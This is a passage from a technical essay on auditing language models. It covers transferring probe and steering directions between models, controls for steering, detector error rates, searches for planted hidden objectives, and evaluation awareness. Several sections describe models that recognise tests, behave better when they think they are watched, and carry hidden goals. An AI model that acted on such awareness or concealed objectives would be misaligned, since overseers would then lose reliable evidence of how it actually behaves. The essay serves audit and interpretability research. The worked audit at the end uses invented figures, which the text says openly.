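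Suppose the source has two numbers per token and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the map's data vary only along the first axis, with a sum of squares $s$ that is large compared with $\lambda$, then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{s}{s+\lambda} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta_S S \approx (0.6,\ 0), \qquad c \approx 0.6$$

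Suppose the target represents everything exactly as the source does, so the correct direction in the target is (0.6, 0.8). The map was fitted without data on the second axis, so it gives (0.6, 0), which points 53 degrees away. The transferred direction is badly wrong even though the two models represent everything identically.

A few additional prompts can fix this. If their sum of squares along the second axis is $9\lambda$, the second diagonal entry of $S$ becomes 0.9. The map now produces about (0.6, 0.72), which is 3 degrees off, and the coverage score rises to 0.94. This fits the finding that adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised the average recovery of induced refusal from 54% to 102%. Small samples don't always work, though, and the worst of 500 such runs recovered 44%.

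Armstrong and colleagues also prove a bound on the angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the target's own. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, apart from random noise, then in expectation

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1, and is large when the target represents this direction much more weakly than others. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1 and the bound gives exactly 53 degrees for $c = 0.6$. But even with task prompts, the average coverage of the ARC direction was only 0.83. At that coverage, the bound no longer limits the angle once $\kappa$ exceeds about 1.8, because a sine can't be larger than 1.

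In practice, higher coverage went with higher recovery. The rank correlations were 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Recovery of induced refusal averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. These figures come from more than 16,000 runs, but the runs are far from independent because they all use the same 11 models and a small number of map types.

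The same coverage score can also mean different things for different tools. The general map had a coverage of 0.64 for the TruthfulQA direction and recovered 77% of its effect, while refusal needed much higher coverage. Among maps trained on the same data, coverage didn't predict which pairs of models would do well at refusal (correlation of −0.05).

The score's most important limitation for an audit is that it hardly depends on the target. It uses the source's activations and direction, and the target affects it only through the choice of $\lambda$, so it could be close to 1 even if the target had no such feature. A high score means that the map has enough data, but concluding that the direction transfers also requires assuming a linear relationship between the two models' activations.

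### Maps that failed in new domains

Coverage does explain an earlier result well. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps on TruthfulQA and tested them on arithmetic problems, then did the reverse. The average explained variance ($R^2$) was −3.83 in the first case and −1.73 in the second, far worse than always predicting the mean. They concluded that models handle the two kinds of reasoning in separate parts of their activation space.

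The later paper by Armstrong and colleagues supports a simpler account. Maps fitted on one domain had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 in that domain and −1.94 in the other eight, but a single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47. The models' activations therefore correspond about equally well in each domain once the map has been fitted on it. When the researchers left one domain out of the fitting, the $R^2$ in that domain fell to −0.62, so a map fitted on eight varied domains still failed on the ninth.

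An accurate map may not be good at changing behaviour. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, a map's $R^2$ had almost no correlation (about −0.07) with how often replacing one model's activations with those translated from another corrected a wrong answer.

### Whether coverage explains Syed's result

Low coverage might also explain why Syed's controls failed, but Syed doesn't report a coverage score. The map was fitted on one activation for each of 115 prompts, so its data could span at most 115 of Qwen's 1,536 dimensions. A random direction would then have a coverage of about $\sqrt{115/1536}$, or 0.27. The misalignment direction isn't random, so its coverage could have been much higher.

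A small number of prompts may be enough if they vary along the direction being transferred. The tools that Armstrong and colleagues transferred are contrasts between prompts, so suitable prompts can provide that variation. Syed's direction is a contrast between two versions of a model on the same prompts. If Syed fitted the map on activations from only one version, the data may have varied little along that direction, however many prompts there were. Syed describes the data only as "aligned activations", which could mean paired activations or activations from the original models.

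Low coverage would explain why a mapped direction was no better than a random one, but not why random directions reduced the behaviour at all. In Llama, a random direction as long as the model's own misalignment direction changed at most 2 of the 115 answers. But when Syed tested the direction carried from Qwen to Llama, a random direction as long as the carried one must have changed at least 23.

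The most likely reason is that the carried vectors and their controls were both longer. Unlike a Procrustes rotation, a ridge map doesn't preserve length, and Syed does not report the vectors' lengths. A long enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so the comparison cannot show whether the real direction has a specific effect. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by adjusting each vector's length until it changes the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount.

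Syed's choice of layer could have made disruption even easier. Syed steered at the last layer, and only at the last token of the prompt. No information passes between tokens after a transformer's last layer, so this steering can affect an answer only through its first word or part of a word. Many different vectors could stop an answer from beginning with code, but few will make a model politely decline to name three jobs in programming, one of the harmless requests that Armstrong and colleagues used. A random vector was therefore less likely to produce the effect in their controls than in Syed's.

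Maps also fit worst at the last layer. With 600 prompts from nine domains, the average $R^2$ in Armstrong and colleagues' models fell from 0.45 at a quarter of the depth to 0.27 at half and 0.03 at the last layer. Even with 5,400 prompts, the last-layer average was only 0.34. Syed used the last layer and 115 prompts, which is about the least favourable combination for an accurate map.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. Three of Syed's four models were also among the 11 that Armstrong and colleagues used, and the two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102% of induced refusal. The two smallest sources did worse on ARC, with recoveries from −25% to 89%, compared with at least 86% for every source with 2.6 billion parameters or more. But the ARC directions from those two models didn't work even in the models themselves, so there was no working direction to transfer.

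Low coverage may well have contributed to Syed's result, but nobody has shown that it did. The two studies differed in layer, prompt count, vector length and kind of direction. One could separate the effects of these differences by repeating Syed's experiment on the same models at a middle layer, fitting the map on activations from both versions and using controls that disturb neutral text equally. Until then, we shouldn't assume that a misalignment direction would transfer as well as the three tools did.

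### Evidence from other groups

Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 pieces of neutral text to fit maps between three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment both ways between each pair of models, which gave 12 cases. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while the transferred steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own. Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of the 12 cases.

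The gap may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The targets' own probes were nearly perfect, so a transferred probe could be noticeably worse and still score well. On a scale that corrects for this, the transferred probes kept 65–79%, and steering did worse in only 9 of 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Still, the results broadly match those from Armstrong and colleagues' general map, and they come from a different group using newer models.

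Syed similarly found that a direction carried from Llama to Ministral separated fine-tuned from original activations with 80% accuracy, but that steering with it changed nothing. So even if a carried probe works, an auditor should not assume that steering with a carried direction will work too.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal carried directions between five models. The carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The result is less informative than the earlier ones because the baseline was already 65.7%, so even the targets' own directions added very little.

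*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, reports that probes transferred well between two Llama models but poorly from Gemma to Qwen. Fitting the map on task data did not help between Gemma and Qwen. This is evidence against the coverage account, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the target, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also had the weakest sentiment probe of Armstrong and colleagues' 11 models.

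### What transfer can replace

These successes all involve single directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits, which they think may need a different kind of map. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that SAEs did not transfer without further training, even though its maps could carry steering vectors between two Gemma models. Armstrong and colleagues' results show that the target models contain correctness and sentiment information, but they never steered with those directions, so they did not test whether the models use it.

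Fitting a map requires activations from the target model, and anyone who has them can also test the direction on that model. Transfer therefore saves the work of labelling examples but still requires access to the target model.

How much labelling the transfer saves depends on the direction. For refusal, it saves none, because choosing 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to fit the map already requires labelling them. A direction built in the target model from those prompts recovered 97% of the effect of the target's usual direction, compared with 103% for the carried one. For correctness, the transfer saves some labelling. The best carried ARC direction was about as good as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. A direction built in the target with answers to all 200 questions did better, at 109% compared with 88% for the carried one.

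Transferring a direction could save more work for a property like deception, where reliable labels are hard to get. Researchers could train a small source model to lie in known ways, find a direction for lying in it, and transfer that direction to a large target. But fitting the map would require prompts on which the target's activations vary in the relevant way, and an auditor may not know when the target lies. If the map is fitted without such cases, the transferred direction could miss them, much as Ying and colleagues' probes missed sycophantic lies. The auditor would also still need some known lies from the target to check whether the direction detects them.

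## What an audit must still check on the target model

Anyone who can fit a map to a target model can also test that model directly, so extrapolating from another model can look either impossible or unnecessary. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel called the same problem in biology and social science the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers study rats because they can't run the same experiment on people, but checking that people respond as rats do seems to require that experiment.

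### Comparing only the steps that may differ

Steel's answer, which Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is for researchers to first work out the steps of the process in the source. They then check the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ and a difference would change the conclusion.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. This showed that rats were the better guide to humans, and researchers didn't have to trace the whole path from poison to tumour in a living person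 to find that out.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains that the most informative step to compare is a bottleneck close to the outcome. All of the cause's influence has to pass through a bottleneck, so if the influence arrives there in the target model, no earlier difference has blocked it. In a transformer, the whole residual stream at one layer is a bottleneck, because later layers receive information from earlier ones only through it. A single direction that an auditor is watching is not a bottleneck, because information can bypass it through other directions. Ying and colleagues found at least five separate directions for truth in one model.

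Khosrowi also notes that two populations can differ in how common a relevant factor is, how strongly it acts, and whether the causal pathway exists at all. Emotion vectors differ in at least the first two ways. Assistant training changed how active they were in Claude, and steering with them had large effects in Claude but tiny, mostly reversed ones in Llama. The obvious things to check on a new model are therefore a feature's normal level of activity and the sign and size of its effect, along with the layer where it appears.

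Khosrowi's main objection is that Steel's method is better at explaining what has already happened than at predicting something new. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and officials want to know if they would in another region where nobody has ever had one. People there might use the nets for fishing, and existing data from the region won't show whether they would.

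Most safety audits must predict how the target model will behave in situations the auditor has not observed. If an auditor records a model's activations only during conversations in which it never deceives anyone, the data contain no deception to compare with the source. The auditor can try the intervention on the target in a simulation without harming anyone, but the evidence then comes from the target, not the source. The source model can still suggest what to look for, how to build the test and what result to expect, but it can't replace the test.

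### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose sorting claims about a model's internals by the three rungs of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use refusal as their example:

- Association: if activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
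- Intervention: if changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this happens under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).
- Counterfactual: for a prompt on which the model complied, the researcher may be able to say that a certain change would have made it refuse. That conclusion covers only this prompt.

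The four claims about a target model need different evidence. Showing that a feature exists or that a detector is accurate mostly requires evidence of association. That evidence can't establish a causal role, which requires an intervention. Showing that the target has no other mechanism requires more than association and intervention can provide.

A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt with the same random seed, with and without a change, so Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic for simple cases. But the comparison only shows how one change affects one output, and doesn't rule out other pathways.

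Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The rate was highest for papers on circuits. The exact figure is unreliable because language models annotated the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 found such a gap in 53.5% of claims in the main analysis, but in 41.9% when the researchers ran it again through an automated pipeline. The coding also put words such as "encodes" and "represents" on the highest rung, which many authors would dispute. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The examples can still help auditors notice when "ablating this circuit reduced refusals on our prompts" has become "this is the refusal circuit" in their reports.

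### Locating the feature on held-out data

Before claiming that the target has a feature, an auditor should find it in the target's own activations. Reusing the source's layer is not enough, as the valence axis in Gemma showed. The auditor can build probes at many layers, choose the best layer on one set of examples, and report the result on another.

The second set is essential because, with 4,096 numbers per token and 200 labelled examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Choosing the best of 40 layers creates a milder version of the same problem, since one layer may score well by luck.

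The held-out examples should also differ from the training examples in topic, length and format. Otherwise, the probe may have learned one of these instead of the intended concept. The auditor should test the automatic description of an SAE latent in the same way, since a convincing description is not evidence that the feature is real.

### Intervening with matched controls

The specificity control for an intervention should disturb the model as much as the real direction does. Matching the length of the vectors doesn't achieve this, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, instead match the vectors by their effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $c$ the steering strength, the disturbance for small $c$ is approximately

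$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

Here $\kappa$ is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without steering, averaged over neutral prompts, and $F$ is a matrix that describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction. Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 4 for the real direction and 1 for a random one. To reach $\kappa = 0.1$, the real direction needs a strength of about 0.22 and the random one about 0.45. At equal strength, the real direction would disturb the model four times as much, and could look better than the random one for that reason alone.

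Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They built it by averaging the differences in activations between the two answers in many pairs. With the disturbance held between 0.09 and 0.11, steering with this direction raised the model's preference score for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23. Random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. Without this control, an auditor would have credited the full 4.23 increase to the sycophancy direction.

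They also compared the direction with two stricter kinds of control. The first was random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most. They made the second by reversing randomly chosen pairs before averaging, which is meant to remove the link to sycophancy while keeping everything else about the construction. The table shows the results for 320 directions of each kind.

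| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Controls at least as strong as the real direction | Adjusted $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random within the main eight dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Pairs reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The threshold was 0.01, so the direction failed against the last control. That control is not fully neutral, because reversing some of the differences between paired activations can produce a direction close to the original. If all the differences were parallel, reversing some would always give either the original direction or its exact opposite. The real differences were partly parallel, and a quarter of the control directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. All four that matched its effect had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing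 these similarities along with the $p$-value.

A direction can therefore also pass the random control without being exactly right. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one still had 73% of its effect. Someone who transfers an inaccurate direction from another model might see most of the expected effect and wrongly conclude that the target uses exactly that direction.

The test also needs enough controls. With $B$ controls of each kind and a correction for making three comparisons, the smallest possible $p$-value is $3/(B+1)$. With 100 controls of each kind this is 0.03, so the test could not have reached the threshold of 0.01, however good the direction. It needs at least 299 controls of each kind to do so. Many steering studies compare a direction with only a few random vectors, which is enough to expose a gross failure but not to support a strict claim.

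Luo and colleagues' most useful check for auditors is whether steering still helps when the user is right. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user asserts something false and one in which the user is right. They steered two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and scored each in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong, and the method would have looked successful from those results alone. But it lowered three of the four scores when the user was right. The direction may simply have made the model disagree with people.

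The measurements of effect against similarity come from only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues made them after seeing the main results. The second part of the full test covers the prompts on which steering helps least, and they don't know how often a good direction would fail it. Steering from English into French passed the full test in both models, so passing is possible, but none of the passes held when they allowed for a slight violation of the test's statistical assumptions.

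### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector that works on a laboratory dataset may still be useless in deployment, because the behaviour it detects is rare there. Suppose an assistant lies in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In a million conversations, it will catch 90 of the 100 lies and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be right. Its AUROC could still be excellent, so auditors should report both error rates at the threshold the developer will use.

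Auditors should measure the detector's false alarm rate on the target's ordinary traffic, because normal activity levels may differ between models. This is fairly easy because ordinary traffic is plentiful. Measuring missed cases is much harder. If an auditor has only 20 confirmed lies and the detector catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound, $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$). This bound also assumes that the 20 lies resemble those the target will tell later, an assumption that failed when Ying and colleagues applied their truth probes to sycophantic lying.

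Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes in production systems as an example of careful wording. The paper describes probes as promising and reports that they fail to generalise, but it doesn't claim to have found what the model represents.

### Searching for what the source models lack

Recurrence says little about what a target lacks, because the target may have mechanisms that no source model has. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a way to search for them. Their method first accounts for whatever the target shares with a panel of known models, then examines the rest:

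1. Run four open models on the same text and train a single sparse dictionary on all their activations. The result is the *atlas*, in which each latent has a direction in every one of the four models.
2. Run the target and the four panel models on separate, neutral text, and fit a linear decoder $D$ that predicts the target's activation $h$ from the atlas's latents $z$. The latents come only from the four panel models, so the prediction $Dz$ contains only what can be inferred from them.
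3. Subtract the prediction to get the remainder, $r = h - Dz$.
4. Train a second, separate dictionary on the remainder, and look for latents that are more active when the target shows the behaviour in question.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each time using the omitted model as the target. They then fine-tuned each target to have a hidden objective that no other model had: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or slipping the Flying Spaghetti Monster into its answers.

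In all six runs, three for each target, the top-ranked latent in the second dictionary was about the planted objective. In an ordinary SAE trained on the Mistral target, the best such latent ranked 12th on average. It ranked 9th in a *crosscoder*, a dictionary trained jointly on the target and one other model. Wu and Che didn't repeat these comparisons on Qwen. They plausibly explain the difference by saying that an ordinary dictionary uses many of its latents for common words and the usual style of an assistant, while the atlas has already removed much of this.

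The result has limited relevance to a search for an unknown objective. Wu and Che ranked the latents by comparing transcripts in which the target pursued its planted objective with transcripts in which it didn't. They had also trained the second dictionary on those transcripts. They already knew which prompts would reveal the behaviour, and the method found where the model represented it. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no hidden objective doesn't have such transcripts to compare.

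The test of causal role was weaker. Subtracting the top six latents' directions reduced the share of answers that expressed the objective from 100% to 0%. Wu and Che report that the rate on control prompts stayed at zero, but it started at zero, so this control could not have revealed any damage. Most of the drop, from 59% to 5%, came when the steering strength rose from 14 to 15. Wu and Che mention that the intervention can make answers generic, and they report no comparison with random directions, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

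Much of the remainder is ordinary structure that the atlas failed to capture, rather than anything unique to the target. The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's. Even with Qwen in the panel, it left 53% of Qwen's variance unexplained. On neutral text, the second dictionary had 2,939 active latents for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, and someone would have to interpret each of them.

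Conversely, the method can miss anything that the panel shares. If all four panel models recognise safety tests, the atlas will count this as normal and remove it, so the second dictionary may show no sign of it. Wu and Che call their results *panel-relative* for this reason. They found latents in Qwen for framing political topics in terms of law and order, but note that a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might have absorbed them.

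An auditor can estimate how much a search would miss by planting mechanisms in copies of the target and counting how many the search finds. Wu and Che found all three kinds of objective they tested. If we treat these as independent, the method could miss up to 63% of such objectives at 95% confidence ($1 - 0.05^{1/3}$). It may miss more of the objectives that arise in ordinary training, since Szablewski and colleagues found that tools detect quirks less easily when the training is more realistic. An auditor can therefore report how thoroughly they searched and what the search would have found, but on current evidence they can't rule out other mechanisms in the model.

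### What developers check on their own models

Developers have the activations and can run all of these checks. Anthropic has published the most relevant results, on its models' evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass it and still be unsafe.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE latents related to evaluations became more active over assistant training. Steering against them, and against directions from contrasting pairs such as "this is a fictional scenario" and "this is a real scenario", reduced how often the model said it was in a test.

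That doesn't show that the model no longer recognised the test. Anthropic used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. The blog thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model could often tell evaluations from real use even when it didn't mention the difference, and that suppressing the relevant representations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic similarly says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

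A modest effect may mean that recognising a test matters little to how these models behave, which would be reassuring, or that the intervention removed only some of the representations involved. Steering along one set of directions can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show whether other directions also represent being tested.

Suppression can also affect some behaviours and not others. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's representations of being tested or monitored made it more cooperative with people trying to misuse it, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than two earlier models did without steering. The steering may have weakened refusals in general and had little to do with tests, so it would help to know how it affected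 responses to requests that didn't look like tests.

The same notes give a white-box awareness rate of about 29% of audit scenarios and suggest that the model's behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable signal. How much more reliable depends on the detector's errors. If it flags a share $s$ of the scenarios that the model recognises as tests and a share $e$ of those it doesn't, and the total share flagged is $f$, the true share $p$ is

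$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

The raw figure of 29% is consistent with very different rates of recognition. With illustrative values of $s = 0.6$ and $e = 0.05$, the model would recognise 44% of the scenarios as tests, including about a quarter of those without a flag. With $s = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, it would recognise only 13%.

Even developers sometimes extrapolate from one model to another. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on activations from a middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, according to hugobowne's notes in *White-Box Interpretability*. If that snapshot differs from the released model, the snapshot is the source and the released model is a very closely related target. The developer can check with little effort whether the SAE still works on the released model by testing how well it reconstructs that model's activations and whether the latents the developer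 relies on still respond to the same inputs.

Findings can also transfer without any such check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, so whatever researchers find inside one is inside the other too.

### What outside auditors can reach

Each claim requires a certain kind of access to the target. The table shows the least that would do.

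| Access to the target | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model behaves, and how its behaviour changes with the prompt |
| Activations, without changing them | Whether a feature is present and how often a detector is wrong |
| Activations that the auditor can change | Whether a direction has a causal role |
| All of these, plus permission to fine-tune a copy | How much a search for unknown mechanisms would miss |

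Outside testers get some access before a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says the findings were consistent with its own assessment of the model's ability to automate AI research. Testers can largely assess that ability from outputs. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent model, that was stronger at AI research than the released version. How well results from an early version apply to the released model depends on how similar the two are, so an audit report should name the exact version tested.

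Developers have understandable reasons not to hand over more. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and large numbers of activations could help a competitor imitate it. But most of the checks above don't require either to leave the developer's computers. The auditor could send a program that computes a probe's score for each of 1,000 prompts and receive only the 1,000 scores. The underlying activations for one token per prompt would be about four million numbers, even in a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B.

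Under this arrangement, the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. The auditor could catch an obvious substitution by comparing the answers with those from the public service. The developer would also see the auditor's prompts, so the auditor would need new ones for the next model.

Auditors who only see outputs can still learn something about evaluation awareness. They could write each harmful request in two versions, one resembling a test and the other a real user's message. If the model complied with 6% of the first kind and 12% of the second, its behaviour would evidently depend on those cues. For many decisions, this direct evidence about the target would matter more than whether it has a particular direction. It wouldn't show how the model recognises the cues, or whether monitoring a direction would reveal when it does.

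An auditor without access to the target model's activations may also report what researchers have found in open models, as long as the report keeps this separate from what the auditor observed. For example, the report could say, "Several open models have a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. We had no access to this model's activations and don't know whether it has one." The report can add reasons to expect a similar direction, such as shared training data. It should not say "we found no evidence of hidden objectives", because readers will assume the auditor could have found some.

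### A worked audit: evaluation awareness

Suppose researchers find a direction in an open model that separates safety tests from real use, and suppressing it makes the model behave worse in tests. An auditor wants to know whether the same is true of a commercial assistant. The developer agrees to run the auditor's code, including interventions, on the released version. The results below are invented.

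The auditor first rebuilds the direction in the assistant, using 200 transcripts of tests and 200 of ordinary use. The best layer is much later than in the open model. On new transcripts the AUROC is 0.97, but the tests are longer and more neatly written than real messages. When the auditor rewrites 100 of each to match in length and style, the AUROC falls to 0.78. The assistant's activations therefore contain some information about whether a conversation is a test, beyond these surface differences. But the labels only record which transcripts were tests, so the probe may be using information that the assistant never uses to recognise one.

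Next, the auditor suppresses the direction while the assistant works through simulated tasks that offer a chance to do harm. The share of harmful actions rises from 2% to 7%. Suppressing a random direction with the same effect on neutral text raises the share to 4% on average, and to no more than 6% for any of the 320 tested. General disruption therefore accounts for about two of the five percentage points.

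The remaining three points could still come from weaker refusals instead of a failure to recognise the test. To find out, the auditor repeats the experiment on versions of the tasks that look like real use. If the direction works by making the assistant recognise tests, suppressing it should have less effect there. Suppressing it raises harmful actions from 6% to 9%, while random directions raise them to 8% on average. Subtracting the rise caused by random directions leaves an effect of three points on tasks that look like tests and one point on tasks that don't. This supports the original explanation, but some of the effect seems unrelated to recognising tests.

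The developer also wants to use the direction as a detector, to discard any test the assistant recognises. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary conversations, the detector flags 60% of the rewritten tests. The auditor can't tell how many of the other 40% the assistant recognised but the detector missed, and so can't assume that the assistant took the unflagged tests to be real.

Finally, the developer asks whether the assistant has any other way of recognising tests. The auditor removes the direction from the activations and trains a second probe on the remainder. This probe reaches an AUROC of 0.74. The auditor then fits an atlas built on four open models and compares the remainder on tests with the remainder on ordinary transcripts. One of the top latents is active on a file path that appears only in the developer's testing software. Studies of open models could not have found this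 latent, because no open model was trained in that software.

The auditor reports that the assistant's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, and that suppressing one direction modestly increases harmful actions, more so in tasks that look like tests. The auditor names the model version, the layer, the prompts and the open models in the atlas, advises against using the detector to certify tests, and states that the assistant has at least one other internal signal that could reveal a test. The idea for the first experiment came from the open model, but all these conclusions rest on measurements of the assistant.
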